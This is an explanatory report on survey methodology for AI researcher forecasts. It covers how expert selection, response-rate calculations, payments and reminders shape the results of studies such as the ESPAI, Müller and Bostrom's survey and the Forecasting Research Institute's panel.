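The charge is mostly wrong about the 2026 paper. O'Donovan and colleagues name the website, the four sections and the exact dates, and give the number of authors found and invited. AI Impacts discloses about as much about its own list for the ESPAI. The complaint that the researchers chose the population applies to every survey. AI Impacts, for example, also had to decide which venues counted as the top ones.

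Some of the criticism still holds. The figure of 43,325 articles looks low for four of arXiv's busiest sections over more than four years, and the paper does not explain whether it is a complete count or a selection. It also does not describe how the team found almost 100,000 email addresses, or how many emails bounced. If addresses were easier to find for some authors than for others, the invitations were random only among the authors whose addresses the team had. An outsider could repeat the search but might not get the same list.

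### Authors as experts

In the ESPAI's FAQ, Katja Grace defends contacting every author the team can find at a fixed set of venues as more transparent than judging who is an expert or letting the survey spread from person to person. A fixed rule stops organisers from favouring people who agree with them. It also keeps out enthusiasts. A few people have written to AI Impacts to check that colleagues interested in AI safety had received an invitation, and an open link would have let those colleagues take the survey without one. The rule also allowed AI Impacts to remove replies from people it had invited by mistake in the 2024 round, which would make no sense in a survey open to anyone.

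The same rule can also be applied in later surveys, which allows comparisons over time, but this is less of an advantage than it appears because the conferences have grown.

The main objection to surveying published authors is that publishing a paper is weak evidence that someone knows when HLMI will arrive. An accepted paper shows that reviewers approved of a piece of technical work, often on a narrow problem. In the 2016 survey, a third of the respondents said they had thought "very little" or "a little" about when HLMI would be developed. O'Donovan and colleagues object that the ESPAI treats its respondents as having privileged access to knowledge about the future. They also cite research in the sociology of technology suggesting that the people closest to a technology tend to be more uncertain about it than those one step removed. If that is true of AI, a single average date hides much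 of the respondents' uncertainty.

Grace and colleagues, who organise the ESPAI, concede that their respondents are experts in AI and not in forecasting, and that specialists in a subject have often forecast poorly. The report on the 2016 survey cites a long study of political experts, who did worse than crude statistical extrapolation. It gives two reasons why AI may be different. Progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy has been surprisingly regular over long periods, and the average of many people's predictions is usually much better than that of one person picked at random.

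Neither reason is a strong argument for asking authors in particular. If progress is regular, one could extrapolate the trend without asking anyone. Averaging cancels out errors that differ from person to person, but not errors that most of the group share. Question wording had a large effect on the ESPAI's answers, which suggests that shared errors exist.

The better argument for surveying published authors is that they know the technology and have watched it develop, and no other group is obviously better qualified. O'Donovan and colleagues also invited published authors, but with a lower bar, because they counted arXiv papers, which need not have passed peer review. O'Donovan and colleagues disagree with the ESPAI mainly about what to ask. They asked about researchers' attitudes and worries, and authors are by definition the right people to answer such questions, because the survey is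 measuring their opinions. Authors' opinions are only indirect evidence of when AI will reach a given milestone.

Surveying only highly cited researchers would probably not have changed the forecasts much. In both 2016 and 2023, the organisers compared respondents with many citations to those with few, and found that citation count did not predict when people expected HLMI. The 2023 comparison included only 229 people, so it could have missed a moderate difference. It also does not show whether other kinds of expertise, such as practice at forecasting, would make a difference.

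## How results shift with the experts chosen

Most surveys of AI researchers sample from a single list, so they cannot show how another list would have changed the answers. Comparing two surveys helps only a little, because they usually differ in year and wording as well as in whom they asked. The clearest evidence comes from the few projects that asked several groups the same questions at about the same time.

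### One questionnaire, four groups

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, sent one short questionnaire to four groups between November 2012 and May 2013:

- people who had attended a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, which Müller had organised
- people at two linked conferences in Oxford on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities like a human's
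- members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers
- the 100 most cited living authors in AI, according to a Microsoft database

Each person gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. Müller and Bostrom defined HLMI as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a ...", which is an easier target than the ESPAI's HLMI, which has to beat people at every task.

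| Group | Invited | Replied | Response rate | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy of AI conference | 88 | 43 | 49% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI conferences | 111 | 72 | 65% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek AI association | 250 | 26 | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most cited authors | 100 | 29 | 29% | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All four | 549 | 170 | 31% | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

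The pooled median year for a 50% chance is 2040, the same as the AGI group's median, while the medians of the other three groups were 2048 or 2050. AGI attendees made up 20% of those invited but 42% of those who replied. Without them, the pooled median would have been between 2048 and 2050, because a pooled median always lies between the lowest and highest group medians. Müller and Bostrom summarise the result as "around 2040-2050", which covers all four groups, but the pooled figure alone mostly reflects the answers of the AGI attendees.

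Müller and Bostrom think the response rates differed because the people at the conferences knew who was writing to them, while most of the Greek members and the highly cited authors probably did not. They also had no individual addresses for the Greek association, so they wrote to its mailing list. If their explanation is right, the AGI group's weight in the total depended more on whether people knew Müller and Bostrom than on opinions about HLMI. That weight still moved the pooled median by eight to ten years.

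The mix of groups mattered more for other questions. Müller and Bostrom asked how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of HLMI. The median answer was 90% among AGI attendees and between 50% and 60% in the other groups. The pooled median of 75% is therefore well above the median in three of the four groups.

The average probability given to HLMI having an extremely bad long-run effect, such as human extinction, was 24% among AGI attendees, 18% among people from the philosophy conference, 8% among the most cited authors and 6% in the Greek association. The pooled average was 18%. If each group counted in proportion to the number invited instead of the number who replied, the average would fall to about 12%. That figure also has a weakness, because it uses the answers of 26 Greek members to represent all 250 who were invited.

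The gap in dates is less certain than it looks in the table. With only 26 or 29 people in a group, the median can jump between the round years that people tend to name, such as 2040 and 2050. The mean year for a 50% chance was nearly the same in both groups, at 2073 among AGI attendees and 2072 among the most cited authors. But a few people named very distant years (the form accepted any year up to 5000), which makes the means later and too noisy to show that the two groups agreed.

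Some members belonged to more than one group, and Müller and Bostrom counted their answers once in each group, so the 170 replies come from somewhat fewer than 170 people. They also left out anyone who ticked "never" (7 people for the 50% date and 28 for the 90% date), so the 90% dates are too early as a summary of everyone who replied.

The first ESPAI, in 2016, gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061, about 20 years later than Müller and Bostrom's pooled figure. Removing the AGI attendees from Müller and Bostrom's sample would close roughly half of that gap. The rest could easily come from the ESPAI's harder definition of HLMI, or from its averaging whole probability curves and keeping the "never" answers.

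### AGI specialists and other AI researchers

AI Impacts found a larger gap when it compared the two kinds of researcher in a collection of public predictions. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* sorts the people who made them into AGI researchers, other AI researchers, futurists and everyone else. It then converts each statement into the first year in which the speaker seemed to think human-level AI more likely than not. In 2015 the AGI researchers' dates were earlier than the other AI researchers' by about five years at the most optimistic end of each group. At the least optimistic end they were earlier by at least sixty. Among predictions made since 2000, the groups' median years spanned seventy years, according to AI Impacts' *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*

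Public predictions are a poor substitute for a survey because they come only from people who volunteered them. Someone who expects nothing remarkable for a century has little reason to volunteer a prediction, and a typical AI researcher may have made none at all.

Polls at conferences show a similar pattern. Müller and Bostrom report one from a 2006 meeting at Dartmouth College marking fifty years of AI research, where 100 of 123 people thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, or would never do it. Three years later, 21 people at an AGI conference gave a median date of 2040 for a machine passing the Turing test (holding a conversation that a judge can't tell from a human's) and 2045 for one doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize. Because the polls asked about different achievements and the second sample is tiny, they show only the direction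 of the gap between the two groups.

Median estimates can also differ by ten years between conferences attended by largely the same people. Respondents at a 2011 conference in Oxford, whose audience overlapped heavily with that of the 2009 AGI conference, gave a median of 2050 for human-level machine intelligence.

One explanation for why AGI specialists expect general AI sooner than other AI researchers do is self-selection. A researcher who thinks it is a century away has little reason to spend a career on it, so those who do work on it will mostly expect it sooner. The other explanation is that AGI specialists have spent more time on the question and may have noticed something that a specialist in, say, image recognition has not.

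In *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, AI Impacts argues that the bias from optimists choosing to work on AGI is probably no larger than the gap between the forecasts of AGI researchers and other AI researchers, which it puts at roughly two decades. Part of that gap arises because the other group has lost its optimists and so is too pessimistic. For example, if 1,000 researchers expect human-level AI in 40 years on average, and the 100 who choose to work on AGI expect it in 22, the remaining 900 average 42 years. The gap between the groups is 20 years, but the AGI group's average is 18 years earlier than the whole field's, and the other group's is 2 years later.

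The limit holds only if nothing shifts forecasts the other way. If working on AGI taught people how hard it is, they would forecast later dates, and the gap would understate their initial optimism. AI Impacts accepts that expertise could shift forecasts in either direction and is hard to rule out as the cause of the gap.

Surveying the same people over time would help distinguish the two explanations. If self-selection is the cause, students who go into AGI research should already predict earlier dates than their classmates when they start. If they learn something from the work, the two groups should start with similar predictions that later diverge. Organisers could question doctoral students before they choose a topic and again five years later, but none of the surveys described here did this.

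Checking forecasts of nearer milestones would also help, since specialists who know more should be more accurate. But when progress is fast, a forecaster who is always optimistic will beat one who is always cautious, even without knowing more. To show that they know more, specialists would have to do better on the milestones that arrived late as well as on those that arrived early.

### Familiarity with AI safety

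The same puzzle arises with AI risk, where the people who know the arguments best are also the most worried. Field (2025) emailed about 1,090 people for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and received 111 replies (about 10%). Most of those he invited were NeurIPS authors. He added about 100 doctoral students, about 20 of his own LinkedIn connections and the AI safety researchers on the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey.

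Respondents reported how well they knew four ideas from AI safety research and rated their agreement with nine statements about AI from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The safety researchers' answers differed greatly from everyone else's. Their average agreement that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI was 1.6, compared with 3.3 for academics and 3.6 for people in industry. Their average agreement that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about was 1.9, compared with 3.2 for academics and 2.9 for people in industry.

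The percentages that Field reports for each profession are consistent with a total of 86 people: 57 academics, 14 people in industry, 8 safety researchers and 7 others. The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. Seven people, mostly from one fellowship, can't represent the views of safety researchers in general.

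The comparison by familiarity uses more of the sample. Scalable oversight is the study of how to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Among respondents who knew it at least fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off AI systems that behave badly, compared with 41% of the others. Instrumental convergence is the idea that capable agents will pursue aims such as self-preservation whatever their final goal. Respondents more familiar with it tended to agree less that people overstate the risks, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that answer. Some of the correlation may come from the handful of safety researchers, who know the terms and worry about the risks.

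Field's abstract mistakenly says that 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence. In his detailed results, 21% knew the idea well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it.

Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. But people who are already worried are more likely to read about AI safety, and his survey can't show which came first. The 2023 ESPAI had a much larger sample but the same difficulty. Respondents who had thought a lot about the question gave a median 9% chance of AI causing human extinction or similar disempowerment, and those who had thought little about it gave 5%. Grace and colleagues point out that people may think about the subject because it concerns them.

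Field also ran a small experiment that comes closer to separating the two. He randomly assigned each respondent one of four short passages to read, three about the dangers of advanced technology and one an ordinary news article about AI, and asked for their views before and after. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. If ignorance of the arguments were the main cause of scepticism, reading an argument should have changed people's views more. However, the test is weak because only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each passage, and people can learn little from a few minutes with an extract.

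Field did not ask when AGI would arrive, so these results give no date for it. They do show that a list with more safety researchers would produce a higher average level of worry.

### Experts, superforecasters and the public

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has repeatedly surveyed the same experts since June 2025 in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It chose them for their standing in their fields instead of starting from a list of authors. They include highly cited computer scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at AI companies and people who work on AI policy. The original panel had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people from policy organisations, so about 35% were policy specialists and more than half came from outside computer science and the AI industry.

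This selection method includes some people the ESPAI would miss, such as company staff who publish nothing. It also makes the result depend on whom the institute considers a leading expert.

The institute puts the same questions to two other groups. One is about 60 superforecasters, people who were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments on world events. The other is about 1,400 members of the American public, weighted to match the national population. Many in the public group had been especially engaged participants in earlier research, and weighting by age or education would not correct for that.

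Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the April and May 2026 survey wave. The panel estimated when most of its members would agree that AGI existed. AGI meant a commercial system that could outperform the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

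Both dates are conditional on AGI arriving this century. Multiplying the 80% chance that it does by the 50% chance that it would then arrive by 2050 gives a 40% chance by 2050. The same calculation with the experts' 75% date, 2065, gives 60%. Their overall 50% date is therefore roughly between 2050 and 2065, though medians from separate questions don't multiply exactly.

The 2024 ESPAI gave 2042 for HLMI. The panel gave a later date, even though it answered more than a year after the conference authors. Its definition might have been expected to produce an earlier date, because it ignores physical work and allows machines to cost more than people. The panel's experts may be more cautious than conference authors, but the cause could also be the standard of the top tenth of professionals or the need for most of the panel to agree. The two surveys differ in too many ways to tell.

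Comparisons within the panel are cleaner because all three groups answered the same questions in the same weeks. Two questions in this table use a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR measures how long software tasks would take a skilled person and finds the longest tasks that models complete at a given success rate.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
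| Median date for AI to complete 8-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Longest task completed with 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Importance of AI by 2040, on a scale where electricity is 8 and agriculture is 9 | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
| Share expecting a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

Experts and superforecasters gave similar answers on the importance of AI, while the public expected less from it. On the software tasks, the superforecasters gave slightly earlier dates than the experts. This counts against the view that experts give early dates only because they are enthusiasts, since the superforecasters were chosen for their accuracy on other subjects. But the superforecasters may have read the experts' published forecasts and moved towards them, which would make their agreement weaker evidence.

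The question about the end of 2026 will be one of the first to show which group was more accurate. On 8 May 2026, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. With more than seven months of the year left, this was already above the public's median and close to the other two groups' medians. All three groups' forecasts may prove too low.

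### Extinction risk in a 2022 tournament

On extinction risk, superforecasters and experts disagreed widely. In a forecasting tournament in 2022, Karger and colleagues asked several groups how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. Grace and colleagues give the results:

| Group | Median probability | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49% to 10% |
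| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.00% to 4.03% |
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14% |

There were 88 superforecasters, 15 general existential risk experts (who study threats to humanity's survival), and a combined 59 AI, nuclear and biological experts. The AI experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters', but the AI experts' interval is very wide and its lower end overlaps with the superforecasters' range.

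Differences in year or wording can't explain this gap, because everyone answered the same question. Knowledge of AI doesn't seem to explain it either, since the nuclear and biological experts gave nearly the same answer as the AI experts. In all three expert groups, most members work on dangerous technologies or on catastrophe itself. People who think disasters are likely may be drawn to such work, or the work may make disasters easier to imagine. Superforecasters may also be more used to giving probabilities well below 1%.

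Grace and colleagues cite a result by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates estimated the risk of extinction from AI. Their estimates differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the researchers asked, and were much lower when the question included examples of the odds of rare events. Superforecasters may already have such examples in mind, which could greatly affect their estimates.

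The median answers to the ESPAI's extinction questions in 2023 were 5% or 10%, depending on the version, compared with 3% in the tournament. The ESPAI's questions also covered permanent disempowerment, and two of the three versions had no time limit, so this gap can't be treated as a difference between kinds of AI expert.

The size of the gap between experts and superforecasters depends on the question. In 2022 the superforecasters were far less worried about extinction than the experts, but in 2026 the two groups expected AGI at about the same time.

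### Company staff and academics

*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that people at the leading AI companies know the most about the technology and have been among the most accurate about recent progress, though they have been too optimistic. It expects progress to be slower than they predict, perhaps by only a few years, and suggests looking at AI researchers in general to reduce selection effects. Company staff also have reasons for optimism unrelated to their knowledge, since most chose the job and many own shares.

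Where surveys have compared industry with universities, the answers have been very similar. In the 2023 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues found that the median chance given to extremely good long-run outcomes from HLMI was 12.75% among respondents in industry and 10% among academics. Both groups had a median of 5% for extremely bad outcomes and 5% on the extinction questions. The paper gives no separate HLMI date for industry. The organisers checked respondents' characteristics, including type of employer, and found that most had no significant association with views about HLMI.

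Field also found little difference. People in industry agreed slightly more than academics that catastrophic risks are overstated, by 0.3 points on a five-point scale. With groups of 14 and 57 people, that gap could easily be chance.

The Forecasting Research Institute compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists in pairs across the questions in LEAP's first three waves. Of 408 comparisons, 32 were statistically significant at the 5% level, compared with about 20 expected by chance alone. The institute concluded that the groups largely predict similar futures. Each group had between 68 and 119 members, so the comparisons may have missed moderate differences.

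These comparisons all treat industry as one category, so they can't show whether people at the leading AI companies answer differently. An author at a bank or a carmaker counts as industry in the ESPAI, and people in industry were less likely to respond to that survey. Only 20 of LEAP's 76 industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Even if those 20 had predicted much earlier dates than the other 56, the group's median might hardly have moved.

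The heads of the companies give earlier dates. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. He was not answering a survey, and a chief executive has investors and customers to think about, so his forecast is a poor guide to what his staff believe.

None of the surveys described here drew a random sample of research staff at the leading AI companies. That would require a staff list, which only the companies have, and employees would need to trust that their managers could not see the answers. Organisers can instead write to researchers named on company papers, which misses staff who don't publish, or let employees pass a link to colleagues, which favours people who like discussing the subject. Any survey of company employees should say how it recruited them, because the recruitment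 method could affect the result as much as their inside knowledge does.

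## Response rates and what raises them

Most surveys of AI researchers have received answers from between 4% and 22% of the people they contacted. The published rates are hard to compare because survey teams do not all calculate them the same way.

### Which people count

The 15% that Grace and colleagues report for the 2023 ESPAI is the highest of six rates that their own counts support.

| Who counts as answering | Out of 18,459 working addresses | Out of 20,066 addresses written to | Out of about 21,800 names |
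|---|---|---|---|
| Answered at least one question (2,778) | 15.0% | 13.8% | 12.7% |
| Finished (2,650) | 14.4% | 13.2% | 12.2% |

The American Association for Public Opinion Research, the main professional body for pollsters in the United States, publishes standard formulas meant to stop survey teams from choosing the most flattering figure. Its strictest is Response Rate 1:

completed / (completed + partial + refused + not reached + eligibility unknown)

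Response Rate 2 is the same, except that it also counts partial interviews in the numerator. Response Rates 5 and 6 are the highest because they exclude from the denominator anyone who might not belong to the target population.

People whose email addresses bounce are still authors, so they should probably stay in the denominator. Counting them gives the 2023 survey a Response Rate 1 of 13.2% and a Response Rate 2 of 13.8%. The published 15% is therefore slightly high, but a difference of one or two points has little effect on how much readers should trust the results.

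How the response rate is calculated matters more when comparing years. Counting only people who finished, the rate rose from 12.5% (536 of about 4,271) in 2022 to 14.4% in 2023, or to 13.2% if the dead addresses are included. Counting people who dropped out partway as well, it fell from 17% to 15%. The two comparisons differ because a much larger share of respondents dropped out in 2022.

The association also distinguishes partial interviews from break-offs, in which a person leaves so early that they count as not having responded. Survey teams can decide where to draw the line, as long as they publish it. In 2023, AI Impacts set the lowest possible threshold, one answered question. This made little difference because so few people left partway, but the same rule would inflate the response rate of a survey with many early departures.

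None of these formulas measures how many people saw the invitation. An email that doesn't bounce may still land in a spam folder or in an old university inbox that nobody reads. If that happened to invitations sent to a quarter of the working addresses in 2023, about 20% of the people who could have seen the invitation answered it.

### Rates in surveys of AI researchers

This table gives the number of people each survey contacted and the number who answered. The percentages are calculated from those counts.

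| Survey | Contacted | Answered | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 549 | 170 | 31% |
| ESPAI 2016 | 1,634 | 352 | 22% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 2,652 | 524 | 20% |
| ESPAI 2022 | about 4,271 | 738 | 17% |
| Michael and colleagues, 2022 | 6,323 | 327 | 5% |
| ESPAI 2023 | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | 99,516 | about 4,250 | 4% |
| ESPAI 2024 | 19,874 | 2,052 | 10% |
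| Field, 2025 | about 1,090 | 111 | 10% |

The 6,323 people in the row for Michael and colleagues are the survey's whole target population. If the organisers didn't invite all of them, the response rate among those invited was higher than 5%. The figure of 4,250 for O'Donovan and colleagues comes from the methods FAQ by AI Impacts, which describes their sample as 53% larger than the 2023 ESPAI's. According to the FAQ, they apparently excluded 20% of completed surveys. If the 4,250 are those left after that exclusion, about 5% of those invited completed the survey.

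The response rate mostly falls as the list gets longer, from 31% of about 550 people to 4% of nearly 100,000. But the longer lists also mostly come from more recent surveys, so the effect of size can't be separated in the table from a general decline in people's willingness to answer. Field's recent survey had a short list and a response rate of 10%, which suggests that a short list is not enough to get a high rate.

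### The 2024 round

The 2024 ESPAI is the best evidence that list size does not fully explain differences in response rates. AI Impacts used the same six venues as in 2023 and wrote to almost as many addresses, but Portfolio reports a response rate of 10%, compared with 13.8% in 2023 when calculated the same way.

The 2024 response rate is hard to interpret because some of the 19,874 invitations went to people who should not have been asked. Dividing the 1,580 valid answers by all the invitations gives 8%, which is too low because the total includes those people.

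Response Rate 3, another of the association's formulas, accounts for this with an estimate of how many nonrespondents were eligible. About 77% of respondents were eligible. If the same share of nonrespondents were, AI Impacts invited about 15,300 authors, of whom 10.3% answered. If the people invited by mistake were half as likely to reply as the authors, the authors' response rate was 12.7%. If they were twice as likely, it was 9.1%. AI Impacts could find out how many authors it invited by checking its mailing list against the conference programmes.

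The authors' rate would match the 2023 rate only if the authors were about two and a half times as likely to reply as the people invited by mistake. That is possible, since someone who had not published at these venues might well ignore an email about them, but it seems more likely that the rate really fell. Researchers who publish every year had already received an invitation fourteen months earlier. The invitations also went out in December, when NeurIPS meets and many universities close for the holidays.

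The 2024 organisers gave non-respondents a link where they could quickly explain why they did not want to take the survey. According to the AI Impacts FAQ, 12 of the roughly 17,800 people who did not take the survey used the link. People who won't fill in a questionnaire are unlikely to fill in another one about why, so it is hard to learn much this way.

AI Impacts' home page calls the 2024 round the largest survey of AI researchers at the time. This must be a mistake, because the same page gives 2,778 respondents for the 2023 round.

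### Paying people

On 11 October, at the start of the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues randomly assigned 5% of the addresses, about 1,000 people, to be offered $50 or an equivalent donation to charity for taking part. Another 5% received an invitation with no reward on the same day. The paid group had "substantially higher response rates", so the team offered the $50 to everyone, including the people in the unpaid group.

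Grace and colleagues do not report the two response rates, which is a pity because this is the best-designed recruitment experiment in any of these surveys. The group sizes give a rough idea of what "substantially" could mean. With 1,000 people in each group and response rates near 10%, chance alone would often produce a gap of two percentage points but rarely one above about two and a half. The team decided to spend a large sum because of the gap they saw, so it was probably bigger than that.

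The test was also very short. The main invitations went out on 15 October, so the team could compare at most four days of replies, with one reminder on 13 October. Payment may make people answer sooner without greatly raising the final response rate. The unpaid group later received the offer too, so the final response rates could not be used to measure the payment's effect.

The median respondent took an estimated 16 minutes, so the $50 payment works out at nearly $190 an hour. A highly paid company researcher has less reason to care about $50 than a doctoral student does. Respondents could choose a gift card, a prepaid Mastercard or a donation to one of 15 charities, according to AI Impacts, but in some countries the payment service allowed only donations. A payment like this probably raises the overall response rate and changes the mix of people who answer.

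Grace and colleagues hoped that the payment would reduce bias as well as raise the response rate, and they cite a study by Marinescu and colleagues of incentives in online employer reviews. That study is weak support, because reviewing an employer is different from answering an email about AI. Leverage-salience theory supports their reasoning better, since it predicts that payment weakens the effect of interest in the topic on whether people respond.

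The evidence on larger payments suggests that they don't raise response rates. When AI Impacts announced the 2023 results on the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic suggested in the comments that it invite a random 4,000 researchers and pay each respondent $100. One of the organisers replied that they had tried $100 the year before and "if anything it lowered the response rate". The critic doubted this and asked whether the difference was statistically significant, but got no answer.

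Any drop in the response rate when the 2022 recruitment trials offered more money was probably not caused by the larger payment. According to the FAQ, the organisers sent invitations in tiny batches, one after another, and adjusted the invitation each time. If a batch had 100 people and the true response rate was 8.5%, the observed rate could easily be anywhere from 3% to 14%. A large sum from a stranger might also look like a scam and lower the response rate, but the batches were too small to show whether that happened.

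The critic's plan appeared to cost less than the 2023 survey, for which the critic estimated payments of $138,000, assuming that all 2,778 respondents took the money. Grace writes in the FAQ of paying about $100,000 to some 2,000 people, so many respondents apparently did not collect it. If $100 had doubled the response rate to 30%, the smaller survey would have had 1,200 respondents and cost $120,000. If the rate had stayed at 15%, it would have had 600 respondents and cost $60,000. The random error would have been larger in either case, but a 30% response rate would have left the views of fewer invited people unknown.

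Grace suggests that large payments would be better used to test whether people offered much more than $50 give different answers. Suppose that 15% of people offered $50 reply, and on average they give HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047. In a second group, chosen at random and offered $500, 30% reply and the average is 46%. If everyone who would answer for $50 would also answer for $500, the extra respondents must have averaged 42%. The organisers would then know that reluctant people expect HLMI later than eager ones, but not what the remaining 70% thought. Offering $500 to 1,000 people would cost $150,000 if 30% accepted, more than the payments for the entire 2023 survey.

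### Logos and affiliations

In 2022 Grace also varied the names and logos on the invitation. Some invitations had combinations of the University of Oxford, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (which studied risks to humanity), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a non-profit that has long warned about AI) and AI Impacts, while others had no logo. Every combination of logos had a response rate of 8% to 9%, according to the FAQ.

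Response rates varied with the affiliations named in the invitation, but the differences made little sense. Invitations that named Oxford did especially well, while those that named both Oxford and the Future of Humanity Institute did especially badly. Grace attributes this to noise. She also warns that it was not a careful experiment, because she was changing other parts of the invitation at the same time and sending more of whichever versions seemed to work.

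This makes it unlikely that any logo doubled the response rate, but the trial could have missed smaller effects. It also can't show whether each logo attracted the same kinds of people. A safety organisation's logo could encourage some worried researchers to reply and put off an equal number of sceptics, which would change the sample but not the response rate.

### Announcements and reminders

The 2022 response rate rose from the 8% or 9% in the logo trials to about 17% after several reminders. Reminders are therefore the largest measured influence on response in any ESPAI, although no randomized comparison group went without them.

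The reminders worked less well than the first email. If every email had an 8.5% chance of getting a reply from each person who had not yet answered, one invitation and two reminders would have brought the response rate to 23%, and four reminders would have brought it to 36%. The actual rate was 17%, which suggests that many people on the list would not have answered however many emails they received, and that more reminders would have a limited effect.

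In 2023 Grace and colleagues sent an announcement before the survey invitation. It went to the pilot groups on 5 October and to everyone else on 10 October. It invited questions, and the team discussed concerns with researchers who wrote back. All the addresses received the announcement, so its effect on the response rate can't be measured.

The main group received the invitation on 15 October 2023 and reminders on the 17th, 20th, 22nd and 23rd. The pilot groups received five reminders. The survey closed on 24 October, so most people had only nine days to answer, compared with more than seven weeks in 2022 (12 June to 3 August). A researcher who was travelling or on leave in mid-October could easily have missed it. A longer period might have raised the response rate at almost no extra expense, but the short one meant that everyone answered at about the same time, when they had seen the same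 AI systems.

A more appealing questionnaire could have raised the response rate only a little, to 17.7% at most, because just 3,270 people opened the survey. Any large improvement has to come from getting more people to open it, which is why payments, announcements and reminders matter so much.

### Whether 15% is typical

The FAQ describes the 2023 survey's 15% response rate as broadly typical or high for a survey of this kind. The main support is a 2003 analysis by Hamilton, which found a median response rate of 26% across 199 online surveys. Larger mailings tended to have lower rates, and Hamilton expected surveys sent to more than 20,000 people to get about 10%, so 15% is good by that standard.

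Hamilton's analysis is a weak basis for the claim. It is a white paper from SuperSurvey, a company that sold survey software, and it was twenty years old when the 2023 survey took place. People's email habits changed a great deal in that time, and response rates to telephone polls fell steeply over a similar period, so old benchmarks can be misleading.

The adjustment for list size is also doubtful. Recipients usually don't know how many other people were invited, so the length of the list can't directly affect their decision. A more likely explanation is that short lists tend to consist of a company's staff or an association's members, who know the sender, while very long ones consist of strangers. Müller and Bostrom explained the differences in response rate between their own groups in the same way. If so, the ESPAI should be compared with other surveys sent to strangers, whatever the length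 of the list.

The critic on the Effective Altruism Forum also pointed out that few other large surveys are likely to have paid people anything close to $50. If Hamilton's surveys mostly paid nothing, 10% is the response rate to expect from a mass mailing without payment, and the ESPAI needed payment, an announcement and four reminders to get five percentage points more.

Grace and colleagues add that lower rates are common among specialised groups such as scientists, citing a survey of climate scientists. The other surveys of AI researchers are the closest comparison, and they support the claim better than Hamilton does. The 2023 ESPAI had a higher response rate than Field's survey and a much higher one than that of O'Donovan and colleagues, which AI Impacts says used similar recruitment methods. Its rate was lower than that of Zhang and colleagues, who got 20% from NeurIPS and ICML authors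 four years earlier. A rate of 15% is therefore ordinary for an emailed survey of AI authors, and probably higher than most could now achieve with a list of 20,000.

### The standard in medical journals

The critic held the survey to a much stricter standard, writing in the same discussion under the AI Impacts post that response rates below about 70% generally raise concerns about nonresponse bias. As examples, the critic said that the medical journal JAMA asks for more than 60% and the BMJ for more than 65%.

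None of the surveys in the table comes near a 60% response rate. The 2023 ESPAI would have needed about 11,000 respondents to reach it, four times as many as it had. Strictly requiring 60% would exclude every large survey of AI researchers.

Requiring a high response rate narrows the worst-case bounds, but a higher rate does not necessarily reduce bias. The response rate among AGI conference attendees in Müller and Bostrom's survey would have met JAMA's standard, as the critic described it, yet the attendees poorly represented the field as a whole.

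The critic also complained that the preprint of the 2023 paper did not mention the response rate until about page 20, although papers usually give it at the start. The abstract of the published version says that most groups responded at similar rates, but the rate itself, 15%, does not appear until the discussion of limitations on the sixteenth page.

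## Whether people with strong views answer more often

Researchers who care a lot about the future of AI may be more likely to answer a survey about it, and researchers who think the subject is silly may refuse. Either tendency would leave too few unconcerned people in the sample, which would raise the reported risk of extinction and probably make the HLMI forecasts too early. Most of the evidence AI Impacts has gathered is about the first group, and it is much stronger for risk estimates than for HLMI dates.

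### The email

The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Grace and colleagues kept the description vague to make it harder for recipients to decide whether to take part based on their opinions.

The email's wording matters because 15,189 (97%) of the 15,681 people with working addresses who gave no answers never opened the questionnaire. Unless they already knew the survey, they had only the email and its links to go on. Researchers who find talk of extinction absurd had little reason to treat that email differently from those who worry about extinction every day.

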